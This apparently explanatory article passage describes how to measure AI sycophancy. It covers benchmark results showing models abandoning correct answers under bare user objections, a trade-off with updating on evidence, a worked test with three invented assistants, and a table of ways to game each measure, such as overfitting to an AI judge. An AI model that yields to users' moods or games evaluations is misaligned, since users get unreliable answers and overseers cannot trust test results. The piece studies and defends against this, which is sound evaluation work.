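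The count can also depend on the grader. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated part of SycEval, another 2025 benchmark, in which an AI grader marks each answer right or wrong before and after a challenge. With GPT-4o as the grader, 93 of 400 questions showed a change. With Gemini 3.8 Flash grading the same answers, only 40 did, and the two graders agreed on 29. Numerical estimates largely avoid this problem, because nobody has to interpret a change from 75% to 40%.

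### Different objections, different rankings

Huang and Zhang tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 replays of short conversations. Each replay contained a question, an earlier answer (usually the model's own, copied word for word), one line from the user and a request to answer again. A matched control left out the user's line and kept everything else. The effect of an objection is then

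share of answers changed with the line − share changed without it

The subtraction matters because models also change their answers unprompted. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on longer arithmetic problems, and without the subtraction, all of those changes would have counted as effects of the user's objection.

The researchers used two kinds of objection on 240 moral dilemmas. Some stated the opposite opinion, and others disputed the answer without stating one. The table shows how many percentage points a fairly confident opinion and a mild dispute each added to the share of changed answers.

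| Model | Opposite opinion | Dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Sonnet 4.6 looks much firmer than Sonnet 5 when tested only with opinions, and much less firm when tested only with disputes. Across ten of the models, the rankings from the two kinds of objection had an average correlation of −0.01, while rankings from different opinions correlated at 0.82 with each other and rankings from different disputes at 0.88. The same pattern appeared with 80 new dilemmas and reworded lines.

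It isn't clear why the rankings differ so much. Each dilemma had only two possible verdicts, so disputing a model's verdict implied the other one almost as clearly as stating an opinion did. The answer format explains part of the difference. When the researchers asked for a yes or no instead of a free reply, the correlation rose to 0.65, or 0.34 by a more cautious calculation. But pressure also made models say "no" more often, however the question was phrased. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of naming a verdict from the effect of sounding confident. For the buyer's assistant, "I think they'll be late" and "Are you sure?" may therefore reveal different weaknesses, so a test needs to include both.

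The choice of questions also affects the score. Sonnet 5's overall effect was 25.5 points, but it was 91.7 points on the ten dilemmas where the model's answers were most evenly divided. A benchmark with many close calls would make the same model seem far easier to sway, so evaluators should break down results by how certain the model was at the start.

### Faults in the test itself

SycEval reported that models give in more to an objection that comes before their answer than to one that comes after. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that at the two mildest of SycEval's four strengths, only the early objection named an answer, so timing wasn't the only difference. They wrote a late objection that also names an answer and tested it on three small open models.

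Naming an answer in the objection raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14 to 49 percentage points across five comparisons. When both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five. SycEval's figures come from other models and pool all four strengths of objection, so the new results don't show how much of its reported gap came from naming an answer.

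A second, easily overlooked fault is changing where the formatting instruction appears. Automatic grading usually requires an instruction such as "Reply with only the single letter of your answer". When Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the objection to the original question, Qwen2.5-3B gave way 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often on the same 36 questions, but the wording also changed slightly. In a cleaner test with identical wording, the move made Llama-3.1-8B give way 5.1 points less often and made no meaningful difference for Qwen3-4B. A test of probabilities will need an instruction to answer with a percentage, and that instruction should be in the same place in every version.

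### Firmness can come at the expense of updating

A developer who trains an assistant to resist objections may also teach it to resist evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured two kinds of answer change separately:

- *unsupported yielding*, the share of initially right answers that the model abandons when the user objects without evidence;
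- *rational updating*, the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects when it receives evidence for the right one.

They trained four small open models by *direct preference optimization*, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. Some pairs rewarded keeping a right answer under pressure, and others rewarded accepting evidence. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B, as changes in percentage points.

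| Training goal | Questions | Unsupported yielding | Updating on a reference note | Updating on the same note as the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Resist pressure | Little-known facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Accept evidence | Mathematics | +11.7 | +15.0 | −3.0 |
| Both | Fact-checking | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

On fact-checking, the model trained to resist pressure lost more in its ability to update than it gained in resistance. A benchmark that measured only yielding would have shown a large improvement. The trade-off was common but not universal, as the second row shows. Across the four models and four sets of questions, training to resist pressure reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations, but in nine of those 12 the model also became less able to update. Training for both goals at once failed to improve both in seven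 of the 16. Ma and colleagues saw similar trade-offs with supervised fine-tuning and with *activation steering*, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it answers.

The likely reason is that the two behaviours use many of the same neurons. On one set of questions, the 50 neurons most involved in one behaviour included 32 to 45 of the 50 most involved in the other, depending on the model.

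Instructions can produce a similar trade-off without any training. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open models by telling them that several other AI models all disagreed with their answer. On a broad multiple-choice test, the strongest published prompt for resisting such pressure helped models keep 7.9 points more of their right answers, but made them 15.3 points less likely to accept a correction when the other models were right. This loss is easier to excuse than the one on fact-checking, because the other models gave no evidence and a model had little basis for telling good corrections from bad ones. Asking the models to reason first gave them such a basis in mathematics and the physical sciences, where they got better at both keeping right answers and accepting good corrections, by 7.2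 and 9.6 points respectively.

The trade-off may be weaker in the newest models. *FIGS* tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On average, they gave in to pressure alone in 33% of the sycophancy scenarios. A system prompt that stressed accuracy cut this to 5%, and the judge recorded no refusals to accept valid evidence. This is encouraging, but the evidence may have been too clear for any of these models to reject.

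### Building the test

A fair test starts from one question and one first estimate, then continues the same conversation in three ways:

1. **Evidence.** The user supplies a relevant fact, such as news from customs.
2. **Objection only.** The user expresses an opinion or disputes the estimate without adding a fact.
3. **Neutral repeat.** The user just asks for the estimate again.

The developer copies the assistant's first reply word for word into all three versions, so any later difference comes from the new message or from chance. Running each version several times shows how much of the difference is due to chance. The neutral repeat shows how much the estimate changes without new information, and the developer subtracts that change from the changes in the other two versions.

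The evidence should raise the right estimate in about half the cases and lower it in the rest. Otherwise an assistant could score well by always moving its estimate in the same direction. Some opinions should favor a higher estimate and others a lower one, and they should be unrelated to the outcome. Some of the evidence should come as a document and some as the user's own claim, because the source can affect how the assistant responds. In the original models that Ma and colleagues tested, presenting the same note as the user's claim reduced corrections by 7 to 15 points on average.

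After that, the developer scores each version separately:

- **Accuracy and calibration at each turn.** The Brier score after the evidence should be better than before it. After a bare objection it should be no worse.
- **Movement against uncertainty reduction.** The two should be equal on average, after allowing for noise.
- **Back-and-forth change.** The Flip-Flop Index needs at least three estimates, so each conversation should end with another request for the estimate.
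- **Decisions.** Volunteers see the estimates from one assistant, chosen at random, and decide whether to order backup pumps. The developer then compares what their decisions cost.

The last measure has to be tested with real people because they may not use the estimates as intended. They may rely too heavily on the newest figure or expect a trend to continue.

### Three invented assistants

Suppose the developer runs the test on 100 orders like those in the earlier customs example. The correct estimate is 60% at first, then 90% for the 50 orders that customs has cleared and 30% for the other 50. In the objection version, a coin toss determines whether the simulated user sounds confident or doubtful, so the user's opinion carries no information.

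All three assistants start at 60%. The table shows their estimates after the second message. Each assistant repeats that estimate when the user asks again at the end.

| Second message | Never moves | Yields to opinions | Revises only on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please give your estimate again" | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Customs has cleared the pumps | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Customs hasn't cleared the pumps | 60% | 30% | 30% |
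| "I'm sure they'll be on time" | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| "I doubt they'll be on time" | 60% | 30% | 60% |

The yielding assistant reads evidence perfectly well. Its fault is that it treats the user's mood as evidence too.

The costs are again based on $2,000 for backup pumps, $6,000 for a late delivery without them, and volunteers ordering the pumps whenever the estimate is below two-thirds. The table gives the final scores. In the rows for all conversations, the three versions count equally.

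| Measure | Never moves | Yields to opinions | Revises only on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed from "on time" to "late", all conversations | 0% | 33% | 17% |
| Flip-Flop Index, every version | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement minus uncertainty reduction, every version | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration error after the customs news (points) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration error after an opinion (points) | 0 | 30 | 0 |
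| Brier score after the customs news | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Brier score after an opinion | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Brier score, all conversations | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Average cost after the customs news | $2,000 | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| Average cost after an opinion | $2,000 | $2,200 | $2,000 |

The assistant that never changes its estimate scores best of the three in the first row. All three have the same Flip-Flop Index, because none of them reverses a change. Calibration reveals the problem with the yielding assistant, but the one that never changes its estimate still gets a perfect score.

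After the user gives an opinion, the yielding assistant goes to 90% or 30% equally often, so its average estimate stays at 60%. Movement is 0.3² = 0.09 in either case, which equals the average fall in uncertainty, from 0.24 to 0.15. Judged by its estimates alone, the assistant updates like an ideal Bayesian, even though it has learned only about the user's mood.

Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) identify the same weakness in their own test for successive forecasts in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*. The test draws a random outcome from each later forecast and checks whether the forecast before it was calibrated for such outcomes. Only the final comparison uses what really happened, so they warn that a coherent series of forecasts for one event would probably pass as a series for an unrelated event.

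The yielding assistant fails once the real outcome is added to the end of each stream. Its total movement after an opinion becomes 0.09 + 0.33 = 0.42, while its initial uncertainty is 0.24. The other two assistants still pass, because their total movement and initial uncertainty are both 0.24.

Even the Brier score fails to separate the two assistants when it combines all the conversations. The yielding assistant gains 0.09 from the evidence and loses 0.09 to the opinions, so it ties with the assistant that never changes its estimate. With more evidence and fewer opinions, the yielding assistant would score better. It already does better on cost, because evidence saves its users $700 per order and opinions cost them only $200. At these prices, an assistant that reads the documents but also gives way to opinions is more useful than one that does neither, unless bare opinions outnumber pieces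 of evidence by more than 3.5 to 1.

Scoring the two versions separately distinguishes all three assistants. The customs news reveals which assistant never changes its estimate, and the opinions reveal which one yields to them.

The developer would need longer conversations to use the Flip-Flop Index. Suppose customs reports a problem and then says it sent the notice in error. An assistant that goes from 60% to 30% and back has revised correctly, and its index is 30 points. If the user instead expresses doubt and then withdraws it, an assistant that yields to the user produces the same estimates and the same index. The developer can tell these cases apart by comparing the two conversations, since the index should be near zero in the one where the user only expresses and withdraws doubt.

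### How much data the test needs

Comparing estimates between versions takes little data. If objections shifted every estimate by 5 points and random variation had a standard deviation of 4 points, half a dozen questions would be enough to make the average shift twice its standard error. In practice, objections shift an assistant's estimates more on some questions than on others, so a sensible test would use many more questions. The test can be run before the outcomes of any of the events are known.

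Showing that the yielding made forecasts less accurate is much slower. If an assistant moves a calibrated estimate p by δ for no reason, its expected Brier score worsens by δ². On any one event, though, the change in the score has a standard deviation of 2δ√(p(1 − p)). For the average loss to be twice its standard error, the number of resolved questions has to be about

16p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

For estimates that start at 60%, detecting an unsupported shift of 30 points takes 43 questions, a shift of 10 points takes 384, and a shift of 5 points takes about 1,500. These figures assume that the events are unrelated. A hundred orders delayed by the same port strike would provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated orders. The questions should also concern events that happened after the model's training, or its memory of the outcomes will inflate its scores.

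The test also needs a reference for how much the estimate should change. In the invented example, the reference is the records of 100 earlier orders, and a company with a good delivery database could build something similar. For world events, a developer could use the change in human forecasts, as Yuan and colleagues did.

Evaluators also need a reference for how much an estimate should change when a user objects. The user's opinion shouldn't change the estimate for a coin toss at all, but a real buyer's doubt about a delivery deserves some weight. If a company's records showed that doubtful buyers had late deliveries slightly more often, treating every small drop in the estimated chance of on-time delivery as a failure would train the assistant to ignore useful hints.

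### How a developer could game the measures

Every measure in the test is easy to game, but most ways of gaming one measure can be detected with another. This is the main reason to publish the results together.

| Measure | A cheap way to score well | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed answers | Never change the estimate | Accuracy after evidence |
| Flip-Flop Index | Move only partway to each new estimate | Revisions that continue in the same direction |
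| Movement against uncertainty reduction | Never move, or follow the user's mood | The evidence and objection versions, scored separately |
| Martingale Score | Add random noise, which hides entrenchment | The neutral repeat |
| Calibration | Always give the long-run frequency | The Brier score |
| Brier score | Choose past events the model remembers, or copy a market price | New events, with market prices hidden |
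| Firmness under objections | Learn the test's standard phrases, or ignore users | New wording, and objections that contain a fact |
| Response to evidence | Move after every document | Repeated or irrelevant documents |
| Cost of decisions | Choose a threshold that the assistant's errors don't cross | Several different thresholds |

Moving only partway toward the best available forecast breaks the martingale property. Wilkinson and Ferro show this for a forecaster who always compromises between that forecast and the previous one.

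"Are you sure?" is so common in benchmarks that a model could easily learn to resist only that kind of phrase. A developer could likewise train an assistant on an AI judge's verdicts until it scored well with the judge without becoming any more honest. Pulipaka and colleagues cite *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it, and ask developers to use *FIGS* only for evaluation, not training. The same rule should apply to the conversations in this test. An outside tester could write new ones for each new model and keep them private until the results are out.
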